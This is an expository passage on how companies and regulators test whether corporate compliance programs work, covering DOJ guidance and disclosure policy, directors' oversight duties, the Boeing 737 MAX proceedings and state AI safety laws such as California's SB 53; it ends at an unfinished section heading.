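Few companies have that many employees in similar jobs. Garrett and Mitchell propose that companies with similar risks form "compliance cartels" to share what they learn and sometimes agree on a common code of conduct. Five companies with 2,000 employees each could together run the trial in the first row, if the unit were individuals rather than offices. Siemens has organized looser cooperation against bribery. It promises to tell a competitor's management if it hears that one of the competitor's agents is breaking the agreed code.

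### Who gets punished

A company can use its existing records to check whether it disciplines people consistently. Suppose that 30 of the fifty violations involved junior employees and 20 involved senior ones, and that all nine people punished were junior. If rank made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 175 times.

The senior employees' violations might have been less serious, so Soltes would compare people who committed similar violations. His model estimates the usual punishment for each type of violation, then tests whether seniority or performance changes it. If top sellers get a warning for an offense that gets others fired, the company isn't meeting the Sentencing Guidelines' requirement to enforce its rules consistently. A company with only fifty cases spread over several types of offense would probably have to combine several years of records.

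This design depends on what the company records. If a sales director quietly repays a top seller's false expense claims, the case is missing from both the count of violations and the count of punishments. The comparison is therefore most useful when someone other than the managers involved decides what to record.

### What detection software misses

Software that searches payments or emails for signs of misconduct wastes investigators' time by flagging some legitimate activity, and it also misses some misconduct. Soltes points out that employees may stop reporting what they see because they assume the software will catch it, and that people under constant surveillance may feel less bound by ordinary norms. He would therefore compare how much misconduct is detected, from all sources, in divisions with and without the software.

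The number of alerts is a poor measure of a monitoring system because the company decides how sensitive to make it. Garrett and Mitchell recount that Wachovia, a US bank, set its money-laundering filters to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month because it didn't have the staff to review more. The small caseload would have made the system look under control to a manager.

Garrett and Mitchell recommend random sampling to check automatic filters. For example, a bank that uses software to flag suspicious transactions can't tell from the number of alerts how many the software misses, so it has to review some transactions that were not flagged. If investigators examine 1,000 of these at random and find five that someone should have reported, the bank can estimate that the software misses about 5,000 in every million unflagged transactions. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five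 cases.

### Covert tests of conduct

Trials of training are large because the company has to wait for misconduct, which is rare and often stays hidden. A covert test creates the situation instead. In a *seeded test*, someone with authorization places a known fault in a system to see whether the system finds and reports it. A bank might insert fake suspicious transactions among the real ones, or a factory might give its staff a borderline emissions reading that should prompt further checks. For high-risk work, Garrett and Mitchell also suggest having someone ask an employee abroad for a bribe, or staging misconduct in front of employees to see whether anyone reports it.

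Organizations already test their employees in other areas. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and the US Transportation Security Administration tries to get dangerous items past its own airport screeners. Federal law requires regular proficiency tests for laboratory staff who examine samples for cancer.

The main practical difficulty is keeping the test secret. When the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence for police, wanted to slip test cases into its fingerprint examiners' normal work, it made a game of spotting them. Examiners who correctly guessed that a case was a test won a Starbucks card, and those who guessed wrong paid the head of the laboratory a dollar. The laboratory soon learned what was giving the tests away and could make them more realistic.

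A single failure might reflect one careless employee, but widespread failure suggests that the training or the procedure is at fault. A company can also run the tests before and after changing the program, or compare results from units that have adopted the change with results from units that haven't. Failures are common enough that testing a few hundred people may be sufficient for these comparisons.

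If the share of employees who agree to a staged bribe falls from 30 to 20 percent, bribery has not necessarily fallen by a third, because the test doesn't show how often real requests occur or how people respond when a large contract is at stake. Employees may also resent the tests as a sign of distrust. The people who would have to approve the tests are also the hardest to test, so a program run by management will probably test clerks more thoroughly than executives unless the board or an outsider chooses the targets.

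### Why companies seldom test

Most of these designs are inexpensive compared with the programs, so cost doesn't fully explain why they are rare. Garrett and Mitchell describe a "compliance trap" in which companies spend money on programs in the hope that they work, but avoid finding out because the answer could be used against them. If a company discovers that its harassment training has failed, it has created a record that an employee's lawyer could use against it. If it keeps the program anyway, it will look as though it knew about the failure and did nothing.

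US law partly protects communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation from disclosure, but this protection often doesn't cover routine testing, particularly when the aim is to improve the business. Companies do study their own pay and promotion data after they are sued, because the protection then applies. Before a lawsuit, lawyers often advise caution. One published questionnaire for checking legal compliance tells respondents to take no notes and adds, "DON'T pass this around the office for comment".

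Garrett and Mitchell support this explanation with legal reasoning and their conversations with compliance officers and lawyers. They don't report how often a plaintiff or prosecutor has used a company's own test against it. The danger should also vary by field. Employees can sue over harassment, but private plaintiffs can't sue under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Shareholders may still bring related claims if a bribery scandal lowers the stock price.

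People inside the company have their own reasons to avoid testing. The staff who chose a program risk their reputations if it fails, and they may have no budget to replace it. Soltes emphasizes lack of skill. Lawyers run most compliance departments, few law schools teach statistics, and companies don't usually expect legal departments to prove their worth in numbers. Laufer thinks that managers want to do only the minimum needed to avoid sanctions, and that prosecutors are playing a "pretend game of evaluation science".

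The remedy depends on why a company doesn't measure its program. Guidance would help companies that don't know how, and legal protection would help those that are afraid to. Neither would do much for a company that prefers not to know whether its program works. Such a company would test its program only if someone required it to.

So far, almost nobody has measured whether compliance programs work. The Sentencing Guidelines call for periodic evaluation but don't specify a method. Garrett studied 254 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012, and only 54 of them (21 percent) required the company to evaluate whether its program was effective. Garrett and Mitchell examined settlements of discrimination cases brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination. These settlements often required measures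 similar to ones that the commission's own experts had criticized in court, without requiring periodic tests of whether the measures worked.

Companies' public statements are consistent with this. Garrett and Mitchell had two assistants search the public websites of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Eighty-one had posted a code of conduct and 76 described their training. Ninety described some way of auditing or assessing compliance, but almost all of those mentioned only that employees could report violations and that an audit committee could investigate. Garrett and Mitchell acknowledge that some companies may run rigorous tests and keep the results private.

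Even when someone examines a program closely, other companies may learn nothing from it. Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes worldwide, and two monitors then oversaw its compliance for four years. When journalists requested the monitors' reports, the Justice Department objected, partly because the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program. A judge agreed that much of the material was commercially sensitive. But if competitors copied a program that prevents bribery, that would presumably further the department's goal of reducing it.

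### Making it safe to find out

One proposal is to let companies keep their compliance reviews out of court. Some states already do this in particular fields. Colorado protects environmental audits, for example, but the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't recognize the protection and it doesn't apply in federal cases under federal law. A company that operates in many places couldn't be sure that a review would stay confidential. Critics add that companies would use the privilege to hide evidence of misconduct, and it wouldn't require any company to test its program.

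Garrett and Mitchell would combine the protection with a requirement that companies, starting with listed ones, report to the federal government how they tested their programs, what outcomes they measured and what they found. Companies could choose their own programs and methods, but would face penalties for filing no report or knowingly filing a false one. The reports would contain summary statistics rather than individual incidents. Regulators couldn't use them for enforcement, and neither agencies nor private plaintiffs could use them as evidence. Under the published proposal, the reports would stay confidential unless the company chose to release them, although a summary from the University of Virginia School of Law says that compliance data must be made public.

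This would remove much of the reason for fear and give the government many results to learn from. But companies could publish good results and keep bad ones confidential, so the public would get too favorable a picture. A company that wanted a paper program could also meet the requirement with a meaningless test, such as a quiz that everyone passes. Officials would notice, because the company has to describe its method, but they couldn't use the report to penalize it.

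In *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie argue that the data companies collect mostly describe the compliance process, such as courses held or money spent on safety equipment. They recommend combining the numbers that companies and regulators already have with long observation and interviews, in which researchers earn people's trust. They also want authorities to reassure companies that measuring outcomes properly will not hurt them, and companies to let academics study what happens inside.

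Observation could reveal how people bend a rule in ordinary work, which none of the statistical designs would show. But it is slow and depends on access that companies with something to hide are unlikely to grant. Reassurance from a regulator also protects a company less than a legal guarantee would, since it can't stop a private lawsuit or bind the regulator's successor.

### Gaming the measures

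Once companies know which measure earns compliance credit, they may improve their score on it instead of their conduct. If prosecutors rewarded fast handling of hotline reports, for instance, a company could close them all within a week without investigating any. Soltes considers this risk a good reason for the Justice Department not to name a specific measure for each question it asks.

The department's silence also leaves companies unsure whether their programs will satisfy it. At a conference in 2017, a compliance officer whose bank the department had sanctioned said she had asked its opinion of her new training, which was much shorter and, she believed, more effective. By her account, officials would say only that training needed to be effective. Soltes argues that companies should know how officials will judge them, especially when criminal penalties are at stake.

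To address gaming, he would publish designs rather than target figures. A company can raise its completion rate by nagging people, but it can't as easily fake a comparison that links training to later violations. He would give credit only to a company that has at least one measure for each of the three aims (prevention, detection and alignment with the law) and rigorous evidence that each measure works. He wouldn't give credit for descriptions, benchmarks or spending.

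The reply is only partly convincing. A regression involves many choices, such as which employees to include, which years to cover and what to adjust for. A company could run twenty versions and show prosecutors the most favorable one. It could also make nearly every result look better by recording fewer violations. Soltes concedes that his test of training is less informative where a company is bad at finding violations.

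A related objection is that companies would neglect whatever is hard to measure, such as leadership and culture. Soltes replies that these affect the results indirectly, because employees are unlikely to follow a code that their bosses ignore. He adds that companies would still have reason to do more than the minimum needed to satisfy prosecutors, since lawsuits and damage to their reputation often cost many times more than the fine. This incentive is weaker where misconduct is unlikely to come to light, because a company that expects to escape the fine can also expect to escape those costs.

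A company has a harder time gaming a test it doesn't control. Someone outside the company can set the method before any results exist, choose the sample and the timing, and recheck part of the data, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Soltes suggests that the monitors who oversee companies after a settlement should start measuring programs more rigorously. They already have wide discretion over how to examine and redesign a program, so they could begin without a change in the law.

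## How prosecutors and courts judge a program

When a company under investigation asks for credit for its compliance program, prosecutors judge the program on the evidence the company provides, which seldom includes a rigorous test of whether the program works. They use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, whose current edition dates from 2024. Shareholders can separately ask a Delaware court to decide whether the directors neglected their duty of oversight. Boeing has faced both prosecutors and a Delaware court over the same events, with different results.

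### How the guidance developed

In November 2015 the department's Fraud Section, which prosecutes foreign bribery and other corporate fraud, hired Hui Chen as its first compliance counsel. Chen had been a federal prosecutor and had then worked in compliance at Microsoft, Pfizer and the bank Standard Chartered. Few prosecutors have run a hotline or a training course, and Chen's job was to help them tell a working program from one that existed only on paper. She was the main author of the first edition, which the Fraud Section published in February 2017. She left that June, and in 2018 the Criminal Division decided not to replace her, on the grounds that knowledge of compliance should be spread among its prosecutors.

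The department has revised the guidance four times since then:

| Edition | Main additions |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | More than a hundred questions under eleven headings |
| April 2019 | Extended to the whole Criminal Division and rearranged around three basic questions |
| June 2020 | Whether compliance staff have enough resources, authority and data, and why the company designed its program as it did |
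| March 2023 | Personal phones and messaging apps; whether pay rewards compliance and misconduct costs people money |
| September 2024 | Risks from AI and other new technology, protection of whistleblowers, lessons from other companies' failures |

The additions often follow problems prosecutors had met in their cases. For example, employees had been arranging business on apps that delete messages, which left investigators without a record of them. Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) also lists smaller changes in the latest edition, including changes to the questions on training and on integrating acquired companies.

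### What prosecutors ask

Prosecutors judge a compliance program by three basic questions from the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's handbook for its lawyers. Is the program well designed? Does it have the resources and authority to function? Does it work in practice?

To judge a program's design, prosecutors first look at how the company makes its money and where that could lead it to break the law. They then check whether the company directs most of its compliance effort to those risks. A company that sells to foreign governments through local agents should know who the agents are, what work they do and whether their fees are normal for that work, because agents are a common way to pass on bribes.

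To judge a program's resources, prosecutors compare compliance staff with other departments in pay, rank and access to decision-makers. They ask whether managers have turned down requests for more money, and why. Since 2024, they have also asked whether the company has much better technology for finding sales than for finding risks. They look for deals that the company stopped or changed because compliance staff objected, which a company with a paper program would find hard to show.

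Whether the program works in practice is the question closest to the evidence in earlier sections, and prosecutors have to answer it for two dates, the first being the time of the offense. The Department of Justice says that judging the program as it was then is one of the most difficult questions prosecutors face, especially when nobody detected the misconduct immediately. As under the Sentencing Guidelines, the offense alone doesn't prove that the program failed. If the program found the misconduct in time for the company to correct and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that it was working. They also consider whether the program had previously prevented or caught other misconduct.

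This is a sensible way to deal with the detection effect, because a company doesn't lose credit merely for finding its own violations. It works less well for prevention, because prosecutors can't see violations that never happened.

The other date is the day on which prosecutors decide about charges, often years later. By then the company may have replaced its managers and rebuilt its program. Prosecutors look for three things:

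- *Testing and revision.* They ask which audits could have found the misconduct, whether those audits took place, what they found and what the board did about it. They also ask how the company tests its controls and tracks the corrections.
- *Investigation.* They ask who investigates complaints, how independent those people are, how far up the company the findings go, and who sets the investigators' pay.
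- *Causes and correction.* They expect an honest *root cause analysis*, meaning an account of why the misconduct was possible as well as who committed it. This covers missed warnings, the controls that failed, and whether managers answered for what happened under them.

A rebuilt program has no record yet, so prosecutors must judge it on its design and on any tests the company has run. When prosecutors decide whether to require an outside monitor, the Justice Department tells them to consider whether the company has tested its improvements enough to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. This is the closest the guidance comes to requiring evidence that a program works, but prosecutors decide what counts as enough testing.

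### The questions about AI

The 2024 edition contains more than a dozen questions about AI for companies that use it in their business or in compliance. Prosecutors ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, what stops insiders from misusing AI, and what standard of human decision-making the company compares AI with. They also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. If a company uses a statistical model to search its payments, they may ask how it measures the model's accuracy, including the share of true cases the model finds.

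That edition is still in force. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a nine-page memo on companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the federal government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo supplements the Evaluation guidance and keeps its three basic questions. The memo went to the whole department, so the questions now reach well beyond the Criminal Division, which wrote them.

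The memo creates no new legal duties, and *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department said it won't act as a "general regulator" of AI. An AI system's unexpected behavior doesn't by itself make a company guilty of a crime. But using a system doesn't protect people who knew what it would do, or who deliberately avoided knowing if the offense covers deliberate ignorance. Prosecutors are to look at what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it and whether the controls suited the risk. Instructing a system to obey the law isn't enough to show that a compliance program is effective.

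The most concrete part concerns records. Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company can give a reliable account of what people told the system, what warnings they received and what the system then did. If the company arranged for its AI provider to store no prompts or outputs, they should also ask whether that was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A prosecutor could test the records by picking one of an AI agent's actions and asking someone independent to reconstruct it. That reconstruction would be harder to fake than a policy on AI, though good records only make misconduct easier to trace.

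The Department of Justice (2026) announced the memo with a quote from Stephen Weiss, co-chair of its AI task force, urging companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. These steps are voluntary. The department also judges programs by whether they keep companies within the law, so a company could fully satisfy the department while running a serious risk that no law forbids.

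### What disclosure earns

The benefits of a good program now depend heavily on whether the company reports its own crimes. On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department issued its first enforcement policy for corporate crime that applies to all its offices, except in certain antitrust cases. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes three outcomes.

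A company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly will not be prosecuted, provided there are no aggravating circumstances such as especially serious misconduct or a similar offense within the past five years. It pays no criminal fine but must give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate victims where appropriate. If its report narrowly misses the definition of voluntary disclosure, or if there are aggravating circumstances, it may still get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the Sentencing Guidelines range. For all other companies, prosecutors decide the outcome and can reduce the fine by at most 50 percent.

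The company has to report the misconduct to the department promptly, before prosecutors know about it or are about to find out. As an exception, if an employee reports the misconduct internally and also goes to the department before the company does, the company can still escape prosecution by coming forward within 120 days of the internal report. This exception gives companies a reason to read their hotline messages quickly.

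Correcting the problem means finding its causes, disciplining those responsible, controlling the use of messaging apps and having an effective compliance program. But the program can be new. Consider a company with a base fine of $10 million that cooperates and accepts responsibility but narrowly misses the disclosure requirement:

| Fine | No program at the time of the offense | Effective program at the time of the offense |
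|---|---|---|
| Range under the Sentencing Guidelines | $6–12 million | $0.5–2 million |
| After the 50–75% reduction | $1.5–3 million | $0.125–0.25 million |
| If it had met the requirement in full | None | None |

The old program greatly affects the fine when disclosure falls short but has no effect when disclosure succeeds. A company still has reason to build a program before prosecutors are close, because without a way to detect misconduct it is unlikely to learn of it before they do. The policy therefore rewards detection mainly through its results and encourages prevention less directly.

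Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026) notes that the near-miss reduction was fixed at 75 percent under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy. The new range gives prosecutors more discretion and companies less certainty. But the department will now publish every decision not to prosecute under the policy, according to Mondaq's *One Policy For All* (2026).

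### Fewer monitors and new priorities

Some companies pay monitors to oversee their compliance after a settlement. Monitors are expensive, and companies complain that they keep widening their inquiries. But monitors report to the government and are the only outsiders who regularly spend years inside a company examining whether its program works.

The Justice Department has become more reluctant to use monitors. On May 12, 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, told prosecutors to require a monitor only when the expected benefit outweighed the cost and the burden on the business, and to cap the monitor's fees. The division also reviewed existing monitorships and ended several early. Under the 2026 policy, companies that get a near-miss agreement have no monitor, even though some of them have aggravating circumstances.

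This saves money where a company has already repaired its program, but prosecutors then depend on the company's own reports to know whether the repairs last. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*, on October 1, 2026, the department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division made a special section mainly responsible for checking that companies keep their settlement promises. A dedicated team may spot broken promises sooner than busy trial prosecutors would, but it still won't have a monitor's access to the company.

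The crimes that prosecutors pursue have changed as well. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and the department resumed it that June under narrower guidelines. The mid-year review in Mondaq says foreign-bribery enforcement has tapered but continues, with priority for cases involving cartels, national security and the competitiveness of US companies. Health-care, customs and government-contract fraud have become more prominent. In Goodwin's *Where Is Trump Ramping Up Enforcement?* (2026), the former federal prosecutor Jim Gatta argues that the bribery pause led people to expect a general retreat from white-collar enforcement that hasn't happened.

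Bantz (2026) reports in *DOJ Shakeup Has Old, New Fraud Units Vying For 'Lanes'* that the administration has also shifted significant resources to the fraud division, and that the Criminal Division's corporate section is now smaller and has a new name. The Evaluation guidance hasn't changed, but different people will often apply it.

### Questions without answers

Most of the guidance tells prosecutors what to ask and leaves open what they should accept. The heading on measurement contains a single question, about how and how often the company measures the program's success. "Every January, by completion rates" would answer it. Soltes built his five errors out of replies of this kind, and other questions invite them too:

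| What prosecutors may ask | A reply that proves little | A reply that would be evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have compliance concerns stopped any deals? | Compliance staff review every large deal | A list of deals refused, who objected and the revenue lost |
| Can staff meet their sales targets legally? | The code puts integrity before sales | A study of how the people who met the targets did it |
| Has misconduct cost executives any pay? | Contracts allow the company to reclaim bonuses | Amounts reclaimed, set against all the cases in which it could have done so |
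| How does the company measure its program? | A consultant reviews it every year | A test with a method fixed in advance, including what it failed |

A prosecutor with compliance experience would press for what is in the last column, while one without it may accept what is in the middle column, particularly from a well-prepared defense lawyer. How well the guidance works therefore depends on the skill of the people using it, and the department no longer has someone in a post like Chen's to provide that skill in each case.

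Companies use the questions to prepare. The lawyers Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024), in *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, recommend the guidance as a way for companies to assess how the department might judge them. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* credits it with "talismanic significance". A compliance officer with a limited budget has good reason to treat the questions as a checklist, although the department says they are "neither a checklist nor a formula". Nobody at the company can know which headings prosecutors will care about, so a file with a document under every heading will be useful if they ever come. Krawiec described the same process for vague laws, but here the department itself supplies the list.

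Prosecutors could reduce the guesswork by explaining their decisions, but they publish little. A settlement usually gives some examples of the company's improvements, then lists promises worded much like those in other settlements. It rarely identifies which tests prosecutors saw or what persuaded them. Judges seldom provide the missing explanation. In 2016 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the aerospace company Fokker Services, that a judge may not reject a deferred prosecution agreement for being too lenient. Companies therefore have no body of published decisions from which to learn what an effective program looks like.

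The department can reasonably defend asking open questions instead of setting a fixed standard. Companies would game a fixed standard, as Soltes accepts, and they differ too much for one to suit them all. A bank and a mining firm need different controls, and what works this year may be out of date in three. Open questions also let a prosecutor follow up wherever an answer seems thin.

That is a reason to leave the standard open in advance, but it doesn't explain why prosecutors say so little afterwards. If they described the evidence that earned one company credit, they would show that the department takes testing seriously without setting a target for the next company, which will have different risks. Some of the evidence would be confidential, though, and companies might be less willing to come forward if they expected their failures to be published. Prosecutors could start by giving reasons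 as well as results in the public notices that the 2026 policy requires.

### When enforcers set the standard

A company might be wrong to design its program around the department's assessment, even if it could predict that assessment perfectly. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that most large organizations now have "enforcement-driven" programs, which concentrate on areas where the government has been active, such as bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity, and treat some misconduct as inevitable.

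Martinez, a law professor at Duke, sees two weaknesses in this: the government's priorities often differ from a company's main risks, and research in behavioral ethics suggests that tolerating small violations can lead to larger ones. Officials have to accept imperfect compliance because they can't punish everything, but a company doesn't have to accept it in its own conduct. She proposes that each company start from its purpose, work out what could go wrong in pursuing it, and set its own ethical standards.

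Her evidence includes companies that kept offending after expensive settlements. In 2012, the bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.256 billion to avoid prosecution over money laundering. In January 2018, soon after that agreement expired, it signed another and paid over $100 million to resolve fraud charges. Some parent companies have as many as 225 cases with penalties of at least $1 million each. These numbers partly reflect size, since a global bank has far more chances to break a rule than a small firm. They also can't show how often the companies would have offended with weaker programs.

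The shift in bribery enforcement supports her first point. A company that followed the government's priorities would have trimmed its anti-bribery program in early 2025, even though the risk of bribery in its markets had not changed. The Mondaq review warns that the time limit for bringing charges outlasts any administration. A later government could therefore prosecute what employees did in the meantime.

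Her objection to tolerating misconduct is harder to apply. A company can refuse to excuse any violation, but if it also tells managers that it expects none, some will keep violations off the record. The result depends largely on whether the company treats a reported violation as a failure by the person who reports it. The proposal also relies on leaders who want the company to behave well. If they profit from misconduct, the threat of enforcement may be their only reason for having a program.

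### The directors' duty of oversight

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide what directors owe their companies. Directors' duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid doctors who referred patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and compensation. Its shareholders sued the directors, who hadn't known of the crimes, for failing to prevent them.

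Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system that gives them the information they need about legal compliance. They would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. He called this theory of liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff and approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing.

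The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006 and described two ways directors can break it. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and knowingly ignore its reports. In both cases, shareholders have to show bad faith. Carelessness isn't enough, partly because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for it.

Procedure also makes such a claim difficult, because shareholders who bring one are suing on the company's behalf, and the decision to sue normally belongs to the board. To sue without the board's consent, they usually have to show with specific facts that at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, before they can question witnesses or demand evidence. They get those facts mainly by using their right to inspect certain company records. In March 2025 Delaware restricted that right largely to formal documents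 such as minutes and board presentations, which makes informal warnings harder to find.

For two decades, courts dismissed nearly all shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee compliance. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria for years. The board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report such results. Its minutes showed no sign that the warnings had reached it.

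Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. The court replied that following safety rules in the factory didn't mean the directors themselves had tried to oversee food safety. For a company that made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", so the lack of any reporting to the board was enough for the case to continue. The ruling rejects a defense based on paper compliance more plainly than most of the harassment decisions did.

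Most claims that directors failed to oversee legal compliance still fail, but a few have survived. In one, directors of the drug developer Clovis Oncology allegedly ignored signs that managers were inflating a drug's trial results. The oversight duty centers on obeying the law, and courts have been unwilling to extend it to ordinary business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had overlooked the danger of subprime mortgages, because misjudging a risk isn't bad faith. Cases that survive usually settle. A trial over privacy violations at Facebook opened in July 2025, and the defendants settled on its second day.

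If missing minutes are the best evidence against directors, a board can also protect itself easily by putting a safety item on every agenda, whether or not anyone asks a hard question about it. The duty makes it risky for directors to have no reporting system, but it gives them much less reason to make sure that a system's reports are accurate.

### Boeing under both tests

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the federal officials who decide how much training pilots need. Because of the deception, manuals and training materials for US airlines left MCAS out.

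In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. It also promised to strengthen its program for preventing and detecting fraud, and to report on its progress for three years. The Justice Department didn't require a monitor, partly because Boeing had already made improvements and partly because the department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

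The Delaware ruling came in September 2021, eight months after the agreement. Shareholders had obtained a large collection of internal documents, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their claim against the directors to proceed. On the facts they alleged, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly and had no rule about which safety problems managers had to report to it. Managers reported only occasionally, and mostly at their own discretion. The directors didn't hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. Zurn found that they had treated the crash largely as a publicity problem.

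Prosecutors were resolving a fraud, so they asked who had lied to the regulator and how Boeing would prevent a repeat, while the judge asked whether the directors had tried to learn if the aircraft were safe. Prosecutors might have found the same gap in the board's oversight by asking one of the department's own questions, about what information the board had examined in the area where the misconduct occurred. But if they took that area to be honesty toward regulators, they could leave out aircraft safety. The program Boeing promised covered the crime in the charge, which is the mismatch Martinez describes between enforcement and a company's main risks.

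The directors paid nothing themselves under either test. They settled the Delaware case for $237.5 million, which came from insurers, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Zurn had ruled only that the claim could go ahead, so no court decided whether the shareholders' account was correct.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's criminal agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Bolts that should have held it in place were missing. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing disagreed. The department was due to review Boeing's compliance anyway, so the accident may not have caused the finding.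 But the department had relied mainly on Boeing's own reports for three years, without a monitor, and announced the breach only after the accident had renewed scrutiny of the company.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December. He objected to a provision on diversity in the choice of monitor, and to the court's small role in choosing the monitor and enforcing the monitor's recommendations. He thought the government's attempt to make Boeing comply had failed.

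In May 2025 the department, by then under a new administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement instead of negotiating another guilty plea. The agreement was worth more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million that Boeing must spend on compliance, safety and quality. A compliance consultant replaced the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for the safety of the flying public, but concluded that he had no power to continue the case on that ground.

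## What AI safety rules check, and what the incidents of 2026 revealed

Boeing faced one inquiry into fraud on a regulator and another into its directors' oversight, and neither measured whether its aircraft had become safer. AI safety laws have a similar gap. Several now require large developers to publish a safety framework for severe risks. Under current rules, officials mostly check that the framework exists. They have begun to check whether developers follow it, but seldom check whether it reduces the risk.

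### California makes the developer's promise binding

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Each developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft.

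The law covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't limit a model's capabilities or set minimum safeguards, but leaves both to the developer. The legislature noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks as "an industry best practice", so the law largely turned common practice into the legal standard, as Krawiec's theory would predict.

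SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they write, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer writes that it will release no model capable of helping to make a biological weapon until two outside teams have tested the safeguards, and another writes that it will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release such a model without outside tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered, although one developer could commit several violations.

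Someone also has to discover the violation, and SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, a summary written by the developer of the risks from its internal use of its models. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they seldom see what happens inside a developer. Only the Attorney General can sue.

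Employees are therefore the most likely source of evidence that a developer is ignoring its own rules. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing these risks who have good reason to report a serious danger or a violation. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company and tell them each month what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. If the developer is incorporated in Delaware, directors who ignored such a report could find it harder to defend against a claim that they had neglected their duty of oversight.

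### New York adds a regulator

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

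The more important difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law at the developers' expense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. If the department used that authority to specify how much detail is adequate, for instance, developers could no longer satisfy the law with vague promises.

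Legislators in both New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington research institute, reports that the first version of the New York bill included this requirement, which met fierce opposition. California's legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. Both laws now require developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can lawfully report that it used none. According to CSIS, New York's legislators also removed the protection for whistleblowers, so the state's new office may not receive whistleblower reports, the evidence that California is most likely to get.

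### Illinois requires an audit

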